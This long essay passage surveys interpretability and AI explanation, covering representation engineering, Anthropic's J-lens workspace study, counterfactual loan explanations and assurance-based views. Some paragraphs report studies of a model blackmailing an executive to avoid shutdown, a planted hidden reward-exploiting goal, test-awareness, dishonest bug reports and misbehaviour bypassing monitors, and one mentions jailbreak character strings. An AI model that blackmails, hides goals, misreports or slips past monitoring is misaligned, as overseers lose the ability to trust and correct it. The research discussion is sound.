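In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a complex system as one with a huge number of components and countless weak, nonlinear connections. Such systems have properties that a handful of the same components would not. Meteorologists therefore don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain what someone did by adding up each neuron's contribution. Hendrycks and Hiscott think today's AI models are complex systems too, and that research on them should start from high-level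 characteristics and work down.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that people can't fully explain their own decisions. A driver often can't say why they chose one parking space over the one beside it, because too many small influences played a part. They argue that it is therefore ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of a model about as complex as a human mind. They also call it an assumption that a model's reasoning follows steps a human could grasp.

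Their other evidence is that models often keep most of their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. They infer from this that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part. But McGrath and colleagues' experiments showed that a layer can matter even when removing it changes the model's behaviour little.

The weather comparison also leaves out why meteorologists can ignore molecules. They have equations that relate pressure, temperature, humidity and wind directly, so they can calculate a reasonable forecast for tomorrow from today's values. Nobody has equations like that for honesty or caution in a language model. A top-down researcher first has to find such quantities in the network, then show that they predict something.

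### Finding a direction and adding it

The best-known method for this is *representation engineering*, which Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name. Its basic unit is a pattern of activity across many neurons. The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as an instruction to answer honestly or dishonestly. They run the model on these prompts and record its activations at some layer. Then they look for the direction that best separates the two sets of activations. The simplest way is to subtract the average of one set from the average of the other.

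Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average activation is (2, 1, 5) for the honest prompts and (2, 4, 1) for the dishonest ones. The difference is (0, −3, 4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0, −0.6, 0.8). To *read* an activation, the researchers multiply it by the direction, number by number, and add up the results. The honest average scores 3.4 and the dishonest average −1.6. A new activation of (1, 2, 3) scores 1.2, slightly on the honest side of the midpoint, 0.9. To *steer* the model, they add a multiple of the direction to its activations while it runs. Adding the direction twice turns (1, 2, 3) into (1, 0.8, 4.6), which scores 3.2.

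A reading by itself shows only a correlation. The direction might track the word "honestly" in the prompts, or a more formal tone, and score just as well. Steering is a better test, because a direction for formal tone shouldn't make answers to new questions more truthful.

Hendrycks and Hiscott report using the approach to make models more honest and harder to attack, to remove knowledge with dangerous uses, and to edit models' values. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the first steps by having a language model write the contrasting prompts from a short description of a trait, such as flattering the user or making up facts. The resulting directions let them track changes in a model's character during training and identify, before training, the data likely to cause those changes.

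In 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported 171 representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, including curiosity, frustration and desperation. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) recounts that these representations follow how positive or negative a conversation is and influence what the model writes. The researchers call them "functional emotions" and don't claim that Claude feels anything.

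*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* critically assesses that study and suggests that even the functional claim is only partly right. An emotion changes what people attend to, how fast they decide and what they are motivated to do, while Claude's representations adjust its output without reorganising the rest of its processing in this way. Human emotions also have variable neural signatures, whereas Claude's are uniform. The original researchers can therefore say that a "desperation" direction changes the model's text, but the name suggests further effects that they would have to test separately.

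### Explaining a decision by its reasons

"Desperation" is a word people use to explain one another, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended using such words for machines. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, one applies the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, one assumes that the thing will work as its maker intended, as people do with an alarm clock. From the *intentional stance*, one works out what the thing ought to believe and want, and assumes it will act sensibly on those beliefs and desires. People do this when they play chess against a computer and ask which move would help it win. Dennett thought that a system has beliefs and goals as long as this strategy predicts its behavior reliably and in detail.

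Zerilli, Knott and colleagues applied this view to automated decisions in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). When a judge refuses bail, people ask for her reasons, not a scan of her brain, and they accept those reasons even though human decision-making is itself quite opaque. Zerilli and colleagues argue that demanding the internal workings of a machine that does the same job would be a double standard, and that explanations of its decisions should cite reasons too.

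This is a good argument against requiring a full mechanistic account of every decision, but it doesn't show whether a given list of reasons is the right one. We can guess a lot about a judge who cites the risk of flight, because we know how people with that concern behave in other cases. But a network might respond to something no judge would think of, such as a form's layout, and a list of sensible-sounding reasons would hide this.

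Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, try to measure what each neuron is a reason for. They tested their method on LeNet, a small classic network that recognises handwritten digits. They ran 1,024 labelled images through it and gave each image a weight that grows exponentially with a neuron's activation. If this weighting increases the share of threes, the neuron counts as a reason for "this is a 3". The strength of the reason is half the logarithm of the factor by which the weighting multiplies the odds of a 3. A strength of 2.36, one of their examples, multiplies the odds by about 112, which would raise a 10 percent share of threes to about 93 percent.

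They then checked the labels by intervention. They took the 20 neurons in one layer most strongly associated with a chosen digit and drastically changed their values while the network processed images of other digits. For seven of the ten digits, the network then gave the chosen digit about 60 percent of the time. This is fairly convincing, since a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce one particular wrong answer so often. But "reason" means much less here than it does for the judge. It means that a neuron's activity correlates with threes and affects the answer, not that the network could weigh it against other considerations or defend it.

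### A workspace made of words

A larger study from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), examines something closer to what people ordinarily mean by a thought. Its main idea comes from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain does most of its processing in separate specialised systems, and that a person becomes aware of something when it enters a small shared channel that all these systems can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar channel in Claude. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

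They started from the fact that people can usually put into words what they are aware of, and searched for activations that would make the model likely to say a given word at some point. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the running total there would change the final totals at the same position and later ones. The result is a table of slopes called a Jacobian. Golden's matrices, which are exact, apply to one text each. Gurnee and colleagues instead averaged the slopes over 1,000 prompts, to get one approximate table J per layer for use on any text. To read an activation h, they compute

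scores = W_U · norm(J h)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and W_U is the table that turns final totals into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words. The researchers call this method the *J-lens*, and they call the activations that one can build from a few of these word directions the *J-space*.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that such a list could record the model's computation without affecting it. To test this, the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving everything else unchanged, and the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the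 intended new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer, "8". This suggests that the model uses "spider" before it computes the number, and that the swap doesn't work merely because the "spider" direction contains some "8".

The same representation can serve several tasks. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" changed the model's answers for the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred when the original word had barely appeared in the J-lens.

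Other behaviour ignored the swaps completely. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name an author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
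| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to questions about the language changed to match the swap on nearly every trial, while results on the last two tasks hardly changed. When the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at every position, the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. It did better on maths problems when it could write out the steps.

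In his review in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Nanda finds the evidence for some shared store of intermediate results overwhelming. He has replicated the central findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He gives no strong opinion on whether the store resembles the workspace in a brain.

Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, do see a resemblance. In people, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness tends to enter the workspace fully or not at all. As a further test, they suggested giving the model evidence of graded strength to see whether its J-space behaves the same way. Gurnee and colleagues fed the model blends of two country names. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way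 through the model, they stayed close to the activations for one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the blend changed. The theory did more than rename known behaviour, because it led to an effect that nobody had looked for in this model.

### When the details stop mattering

A high-level quantity *screens off* the details when, for anyone who knows the quantity, the details add nothing to the prediction:

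P(outcome | quantity, details) = P(outcome | quantity)

Temperature and pressure summarise much of a gas's behaviour without tracking each molecule, but Lillicrap and Kording doubted that anything similar could summarise a brain's.

The blended countries are a small example of this in a network. In the later layers, it mostly doesn't matter whether the input was 70 or 80 percent France, because the activation is close to the one for France either way.

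Gurnee and colleagues also came close to testing screening-off directly. For 90 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, they averaged the model's activations over other prompts that implied the same concept. They split this average into the part that a few word directions could reproduce and the remainder. The word part accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent. That fell to 6 percent when the researchers also held the relevant word directions at their normal values. For these questions, most of the detail in the activation has little effect on the answer except through the word directions.

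The words don't help with continuing a Spanish passage. Line breaks are an even clearer example. The model has to track how many characters are in a line to wrap text at the right width, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens while it did this. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared, and the model answered 46. Shifting those numbers from the forties to the sixties changed the answer to 65, but the same shift didn't change where the model broke its lines. Someone relying on the J-lens alone would wrongly conclude that the model wasn't counting.

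This also matters for safety. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model might practise some form of misbehaviour during training until the misbehaviour, like line breaking, became automatic and bypassed the J-space.

High-level descriptions can also fail to predict rare cases. Pure water can stay liquid well below 0 °C until a speck of dust or a tiny crystal sets off freezing. An accurate temperature reading predicts nearly everything else about the water, but not which of two equally cold bottles will freeze first. A description such as "this model behaves ethically when it is under pressure" could have the same weakness. In a test that gave Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, the model didn't attempt it in any of 180 runs. That fits the description, but it would also be unsurprising if the true rate were 1 percent, which would mean many blackmail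 attempts in a widely used product.

### Whether "the model wanted X" explains anything

In a play by Molière, a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to induce sleep. "The model lied because it wanted to deceive" can be just as empty if the lie is the only evidence of the wish. The explanation is more informative if there is other evidence of the wish, or if changing the wish changes what the model does.

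Researchers planted a goal in one Anthropic model by training it to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this from users. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to ordinary prompts, including a request to multiply 17 by 23, and found "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words at the start of the model's responses. Neither word appeared in the top 25 for a version of the model without the planted goal. This is evidence about the goal because it doesn't come from the behaviour that the goal is supposed to explain. Nanda cautions that narrow training may leave a model representing its training topic all the time, so goals that arise naturally could be harder to spot.

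It is easy to credit the wrong wish when interpreting the blackmail test. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens first, followed by "survival" and "threat" as the model read about the planned shutdown. When the researchers removed the directions for the first group of words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. This is causal evidence that recognising the scenario as artificial helped prevent blackmail. The researchers left "survival" in place, so the experiment can't show whether a wish to survive caused the 13 attempts.

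Even the first conclusion is uncertain. The model wrote that the scenario was a test in 71 percent of runs without the intervention and in only 3 percent with it. Nanda points out that the intervention may just have stopped the model from writing words like "test", which would affect whatever it wrote next. He still expects some real effect, because without the intervention the model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. At the rate seen with the intervention, one would expect about four attempts in those runs. But all the runs came from only six prompts, so this isn't strong evidence.

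The attempt to change the model's honesty is more persuasive. If the model reasons with representations of what it might say, teaching it what to say *about* a situation should also change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks with a question about its principles, and trained it only on its replies. They then tested it without interruptions, in cases where it had to report on a bug hunt that had ended with a made-up bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for words such as "honest" and "ethical" raised the score to 0.22, although it had made no difference before the training. Nanda liked the experiment but thought other theories could have motivated it equally well.

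Attributing an attitude to a model sometimes helps very little in predicting what it will do. When the researchers started the model's answer with the option it normally rejected, "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens. They call this an unspoken objection, although the model went on to argue for the option in 88 percent of cases. The word may show that the model registered a conflict, but anyone who expected the objection to affect its argument would usually have been wrong.

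### What the mechanist can still ask for

Someone who favors mechanistic explanations can accept all this and still hold that a high-level explanation must be checked against the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations to be causal and falsifiable, and many accounts of what a model believes are neither. Representation engineers can answer that they do intervene on the model's internals. The spider swap meets both requirements, because the model could have kept answering 8, which would have refuted the explanation. An explanation that rests only on the intentional stance has not been tested this way, however well it has predicted the model's behavior so far.

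The remaining disagreement is about how much of the computation between the interventions needs explaining. Nanda distinguishes research on a model's *variables* from research on its *algorithms*, and places the J-lens firmly in the first category. It can show that the model has computed "spider" and will use it, but not how the model got "spider" from "spins webs" or how later layers get 8 from "spider". Gurnee and colleagues also don't know what determines which information enters the J-space.

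The researchers did find some of the mechanism that moves J-space content around, using the high-level description to decide which attention heads to look for. They picked the 1 percent of heads in the relevant layers that were best at copying this content from one position to another. When they injected a concept and asked the model whether it noticed anything, it normally named the concept about 54 percent of the time. With those heads disabled, it did so 9 percent of the time, while disabling the same number of random heads did not lower the rate.

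Nanda expects the J-lens to be better at suggesting explanations for a strange action than at confirming them. One reason is that it produces a list of words without showing how they fit together. "Threat" and "leverage" might mean that the model is planning to threaten someone, or only that it has noticed a threat in an email. Emotion directions have the same ambiguity. As Gurnee and colleagues note, Sofroniew and colleagues found that one direction represents an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the assistant. To tell a plan from an observation, researchers would have to find out what later parts of the network do with the words, which would require tracing at least some of the circuit.

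## The view that an explanation must answer the question of the person who asks

On the fourth view, we can't judge whether an explanation is good until we know who is asking and what they want to know. A safety researcher may have to trace a circuit to learn whether the word "threat" is part of a plan. Someone whose bank has refused them a loan has a different question, and even a full mechanistic account of the bank's network wouldn't help them if they couldn't find the answer in it.

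### Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave this idea its best-known form in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, he treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and each why-question has three parts. The *topic* is the fact the asker wants explained. The *contrast class* contains the topic and the alternatives the asker has in mind. The *relevance relation* is the kind of information that would count as an answer, such as a cause or a purpose.

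Van Fraassen's example is "Why is this conductor warped?" The asker may want to know why this conductor is warped when another one is straight, or why it is warped now when it used to be straight. In a power station, the asker may want to know what the shape is for. An answer to one of these questions may be useless for the others. A good answer must also be true, and must make the fact being explained more probable compared with the alternatives.

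Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen puts no limits on the relevance relation. Someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen can reply that current science rules this relation out, but then his theory gives little guidance when scientists disagree about whether something explains a result, as they often do about neural networks. Kitcher and Salmon add that any limit strong enough to exclude astrology would commit him to an objective merit in theories beyond their agreement with observation, which he rejects. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of his book *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen argues that wanting an answer to a question is a reason to use a theory that answers it, but not a reason to believe the theory.

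Hardly anyone denies the part of van Fraassen's account that says people's interests determine which question they ask. Craver and Kaplan, who defend mechanistic explanation, also define the relevant details by a contrast. Van Fraassen's controversial claim is that interests still affect what counts as an answer once the question is fully stated. He supports it with a story in which someone chooses a tower's height so that its shadow will be a certain length. The height explains the shadow's length, but the shadow's length also seems to explain the height. Critics reply that the builder's wish explains the height, not the shadow itself. They seem to be right, and on their account the causes are the same whoever asks.

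### What people expect from an explanation

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. He complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

His first finding is that people ask *contrastive questions* ("why this rather than that?"), even when they mention only the first half. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if they expected her to leave it closed, but a bad one if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

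Knowing the alternative often makes the question easier to answer. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote about interpretability) argued that the answer only needs to cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the other case. An insect's six legs explain why a program labelled it a beetle rather than a spider, although many other insects have six legs too. But if the only alternative is "not a beetle", a complete answer has to include all the causes. Someone who asks why a chatbot gave an answer, with no alternative in mind, is therefore asking for something close to a full mechanistic account of that answer. Some philosophers think people do ask such questions, mostly out of curiosity, and want the whole chain of causes. Many interpretability researchers want this kind of explanation, but few borrowers do.

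Miller also found that people are selective when they explain events. One short story about a fatal car accident contained over 20 events and 30 causes, but people cite only a few of them and prefer unusual ones. They say that the space shuttle Challenger exploded because of faulty seals, not because there was oxygen in the air, although the explosion required both.

Explanations are also *social*, because people adjust them to what they think the listener already knows. Miller therefore denies that showing someone a causal chain counts as explaining. By his standard, a researcher could use an attribution graph to build an explanation for someone, but the graph alone is not an explanation.

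Finally, he finds that probabilities rarely satisfy people unless they come with a cause. A student who asks why she got 50 percent in an exam learns little from hearing that most students got the same score. She would learn more from hearing why most students got that score, and more still from hearing why she did.

These findings describe what people accept, which isn't always what they should accept. In one experiment, many people who had to explain a patient's symptoms preferred a single disease to a combination of diseases, even when the figures they were given made the combination more likely.

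### One refused loan, explained four ways

Suppose Ruth earns £32,000 a year, owes £12,000 and has been in her job for one year. Her bank decides on loans with a network that has two relu units. With income and debt in thousands of pounds, it computes:

h₁ = relu(income − debt)

h₂ = relu(debt − 3 × years in job)

score = h₁ − 2h₂

The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 20. For Ruth, h₁ is 20 and h₂ is 9, so she scores 2 and the bank refuses.

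The bank could send Ruth *the weights*, the numbers in these formulas. They would suit a developer or an auditor, who could use them to recompute any decision. Ruth could do that with a network this small, but hardly with a realistic one. Even the network in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), with only 40 neurons in its hidden layers, had 941 weights.

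The bank could describe *the circuit* instead. The first unit measures how much of an applicant's income would remain after paying off the debt. The second measures how far the debt exceeds £3,000 for each year the applicant has been in their job, and this excess counts double against them. A researcher, or whoever approves models at the bank, could learn from this how the network treats debt in general, for example that staying in a job can cancel the penalty for excess debt but never earns a bonus.

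A *list of influential inputs* would show that one more year in the job would raise Ruth's score by 6 points, £1,000 less debt by 3, and £1,000 more income by 1. This would help a loan officer decide which entries to check for mistakes. But the order of the list depends on the units. If the bank counted debt in steps of £5,000, each step down would add 15 points and debt would come first. The figures also hold only near Ruth's current values, since additional years in the job stop affecting the score after the fourth.

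Finally, the bank could tell Ruth, "With an income of £50,000, you would have got the loan." Of the four answers, only this one gives her a target without any calculation. It is a *counterfactual explanation*, which states what would have had to be different for the output to change.

Even this may not be the answer she wants. Perhaps the bank lent to her brother, who has the same income and has been in his job for as long, but owes only £5,000. If she asks why it treated them differently, the answer is that she owes more. Or perhaps it lent to her last year, when her income and debt were the same but she had been in her previous job for seven years. If she asks what has changed, the answer is that she changed jobs.

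### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues proposed that organisations give people counterfactuals for automated decisions. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time, and argued that none of this requires showing them the inside of the model. The EU's highest court has since touched on the idea of providing counterfactuals in its Dun & Bradstreet judgment about credit scoring.

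To find a counterfactual, they keep the weights fixed and search for a new input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original application, f(x′) is the score of the altered one, and y′ is the score the applicant needs. The first term penalises missing that score, and the second penalises large changes to the application. In practice, the computer solves the problem for a small λ, then increases λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

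The distance d adds up the changes to all the inputs, after dividing each by how much that input typically varies. As the measure of variation, Wachter and colleagues suggest the *median absolute deviation*: find the median value, then take the median of everyone's distance from it. Suppose this is £10,000 for income, £5,000 for debt and two years for time in the job. Several changes would then bring Ruth to exactly 20:

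| Application | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 20 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Income of £50,000 | 38 | 9 | 20 | 1.8 |
| Four years in the job | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Debt of £8,000 and two years in the job | 24 | 2 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Debt of £6,000 | 26 | 3 | 20 | 1.2 |

If λ is 0.001, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the best solution is to leave the application unchanged. At 0.01 the search lowers Ruth's debt but stops at a score of about 16.7, and at 1 it gets within 0.04 of the target. The closest counterfactual is therefore a debt of £6,000. But if applicants' debts typically varied by only £3,000, its distance would rise from 1.2 to 2, and four years in the job would be the closest counterfactual, even though Ruth and the network were the same.

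The choice of distance also made a large difference in Wachter and colleagues' experiment. Their network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, they asked what would have given her an average prediction. When the distance ignored how much each input varies, the answer was an exam score of 20.6 and an impossible grade average of 8.4. When the distance accounted for this variation, the answer was an exam score of 34.1 and a grade average of 2.9.

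### What different groups want to know

Ruth, the loan officer and the auditor are what researchers call *stakeholders*. In 2021, Langer and colleagues surveyed what such groups want. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) reports that they distinguish developers, users, deployers (here, the bank) and affected parties. Langer and colleagues also separate two kinds of demand, which *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies to the construction industry. A *substantial* demand is that the system have some property, such as fairness, and an *epistemic* demand is that people be able to find out whether it does. An explanation can meet the epistemic demand by showing that the system fails the substantial one.

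According to an industry standard on transparency described in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), end users often want to ask a system "why did you do that?" and "what would you do if …?" The standard lists different needs for safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and bystanders. But the same paper cites interviews in which Hoffman and colleagues found that stakeholders don't always fall into clearly separate groups. A loan officer, for example, can also be an applicant, so it may work better to start from questions than from job titles. Liao and colleagues did this in a list of questions for designers of AI products. Their approach, as *How to choose an Explainability Method* (2021) describes it, treats an explanation as an answer to one or more of a stakeholder's questions.

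Liao and Vaughan's *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) makes a similar case for language models. It counts explanations as only one of four common ways to make a model transparent, along with documentation, published test results and statements of uncertainty. Developers also find it harder to list the questions in advance for a general-purpose chatbot, because they don't know what people will use it for.

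Some philosophers have turned these observations into a definition. Nyrup and Robinson's *Explanatory Pragmatism* (2022) treats explainability as relative to an audience, a context and a purpose. This makes "Is the network explainable?" an incomplete question, like "Is the ladder long enough?" One advantage of this view is that it reveals hidden disagreements. A doctor and a hospital manager who disagree about whether a model is explainable may agree on every fact about it but want it for different purposes. Williams and colleagues extend the idea to researchers, arguing that the most useful way to divide a network into parts depends on the researchers' goal, such as controlling its outputs or detecting deception.

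### True answers that mislead

Each counterfactual in Ruth's table is true, so whoever chooses which one to tell her has considerable influence over what she does next. Suppose the bank mentions only the income of £50,000, and she finds a new job that pays exactly that. Her years in the job fall to zero, h₂ rises to 12, and her score is 38 − 24 = 14, so the bank refuses her again. What the bank told her was true, because a counterfactual of this kind assumes that everything else stays the same, but she would have done better to stay in her old job and pay off £6,000.

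Wachter and colleagues anticipated problems like this. They recommend offering several different counterfactuals, and considering changes in income together with changes in career. This helps, but someone still has to decide which counterfactuals to offer, and a bank may prefer not to mention a rule it would find hard to defend.

The problem is more serious with discrimination. In the law school experiment, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. A bank with a biased network could give every rejected applicant a true statement about income and never reveal the bias. Wachter and colleagues say that statistics on large numbers of decisions are probably the best way to find systematic bias. A regulator concerned about bias should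 therefore ask for those statistics, even if individual applicants are satisfied with their explanations.

### Relevance depends on the asker, but truth does not

An explanation has to be true as well as satisfy the person who asked for it. The bank could tell Ruth that an income of £35,000 would have been enough, and she might well prefer that answer. It would be plausible but false, like Claude's schoolbook account of how it added 36 and 59, because at that income she would have scored 5, which is still too low.

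Miller only partly solves this problem. He says that a good explanation must meet "truth conditions", but in a footnote he extends these to facts that the listener only considers likely. He also notes that a system's aim may be to win trust while the person's aim is to understand, and that a less likely but more convincing explanation might then serve the system's aim better. That is a good reason not to judge an explanation by whether it serves the system's aim.

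The pragmatist's best reply is that who asks affects which answers are relevant, but not whether they are true. Ruth's interests determine whether she should hear about her income, her debt or her job. Whether £35,000 would have been enough does not depend on her interests, and anyone with access to the network can check by running it. Van Fraassen can make this reply because he requires answers to be true.

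Not every pragmatist requires an explanation to be strictly true. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Andrés Páez argues that strict truth is an impossible standard for many machine-learning models, and that people can understand a model through a simpler approximation of it. This is reasonable if they know roughly where the approximation fails. "More debt lowers your score by three points per £1,000" is false for someone with a small debt and a long time in the job, but it is accurate enough for Ruth. The claim about £35,000 is not, because it is wrong in the case she asked about.

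Checking an answer sometimes requires looking inside the network. The bank can test a counterfactual from the outside, but not the statement "the network treated your job change as a sign of unreliability", because many internal processes could produce the same refusal. To test that statement, someone would have to find out what the network represents and how it uses that information. The pragmatist therefore still needs mechanistic research for questions like this, even if the asker never sees it.

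### Counterfactuals for a chatbot's answer

Ruth's case is easy because the network has three inputs and the decision is yes or no. A chatbot may receive several pages of text and write several more, and someone who asks "Why this essay?" has no obvious alternative to compare it with. They have to ask about something more specific, such as why the model refused a request or recommended one medicine rather than another. Researchers can then look for a change to the prompt that would have changed that outcome. Wachter and colleagues cite earlier work that similarly removed words from a web page until a classifier no longer labelled it "adult".

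The smallest change to a text is much harder to identify, because deleting "not" can reverse the meaning and a paraphrase can preserve it while changing every word. Image classifiers have a related problem, since changes that people can barely see can make a network assign a photograph to a completely different class. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that these altered images, called *adversarial examples*, are counterfactuals. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) also argues that looking for counterfactual explanations in deep networks produces them. Adding a string of meaningless characters to a prompt can make some language models answer a request that they would otherwise refuse. An explanation that the model would have answered with those characters added could be true and still tell the user nothing useful.

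Chance matters too, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a model refuses a medical question in 60 of 100 runs, but in only 10 of 100 when the prompt mentions that the user is a nurse. Someone who left this out and got a refusal can't conclude that including it would have produced an answer in their case, only that it would have made an answer much more likely. This conclusion requires no knowledge of the model's circuits, but it takes 200 runs to reach and covers only one feature of one prompt.

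Researchers can also change a concept inside the model instead of the prompt. Anthropic swapped Texas features for California ones and so gave a precise answer to the contrastive question of why the model said "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". Such swaps also avoid the problem of measuring the distance between two texts. But they mostly help researchers, since users can reword a prompt but can't edit a model's activations.

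## The view that people need assurance more than explanation

Many people who ask how a network works would lose interest in the answer if they were confident that the network worked well. The fifth view holds that these people need assurance, and that an explanation matters only if it helps assure them.

### Testing directly for what people want

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that the "black box problem" in machine learning is overrated. Like Lipton, she thinks "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. She also points out that people usually want it as a means to other ends. They fear that a model they don't understand will fail badly in use, or discriminate without anyone noticing. If these problems can be dealt with more directly, nobody has to interpret the model first.

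People can often get assurance without an explanation of the model. A hospital can compare a model's diagnoses with those that later examinations confirmed. A regulator can send a bank pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Ruth, whose bank refused her a loan, needs someone with the power to reverse the decision if it rests on a mistake. Knowing the mechanism wouldn't be enough to settle whether the bank discriminates. Ruth's bank penalised debt more heavily in people who had recently changed jobs. Whether that rule hurts women more than men depends on how often each group changes jobs, which nobody can read from the weights.

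The bioethicist Alex John London makes a similar argument about AI in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They can prescribe such drugs responsibly because they have good evidence that the drugs work. London thinks hospitals should demand the same kind of evidence for a diagnostic model, and that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain could harm patients.

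A convincing mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs for irregular heartbeats, because people with such heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but in a randomised trial of two of these drugs, 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

Evidence of this kind supports a model only in conditions like those it was tested in. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* argues that opacity in medical AI is a problem when it makes it harder to ensure that a model generalises, or harder for doctors and models to make good decisions together. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk illustrates the first difficulty. It would have scored well on past records, because those patients really had died less often. Researchers found the asthma rule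 in a readable model trained on the same data, and decided against using the more accurate neural network. A randomised trial might also have exposed the problem, but only after some asthma patients had gone without intensive care. So even someone who wants only assurance may sometimes have good reason to look inside a model.

### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, also doubts explanations of opaque models but draws a different conclusion. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can understand. A separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, people could use it in place of the model.

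One of her examples is a set of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system whose formula is secret. A defendant can check whether the court has their age and record right, and anyone can object to the use of sex as a factor.

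Rudin's advice works well when someone has already reduced a case to a few meaningful entries. A chatbot must handle ordinary text on any subject, and nobody has found a readable set of rules that can do this. OpenAI's sparse models are easier to read than ordinary ones, but they need far too much computing power to replace a leading chatbot. Courts can still follow Rudin by refusing to let a chatbot decide who gets bail, but that doesn't help anyone who wants assurance about a chatbot that millions of people already use for other things.

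### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

Some researchers who had hoped to reverse-engineer language models later moved towards the assurance view. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team reported on whether these features were useful for a practical task, recognising prompts from users who want help with something harmful.

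They compared the features with a *linear probe*, one of the simplest tools available. A probe takes the activations h at one layer and computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b so that harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. A *sparse probe* does the same with only a few of the autoencoder's features. The researchers expected the sparse probe to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because it has fewer opportunities to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

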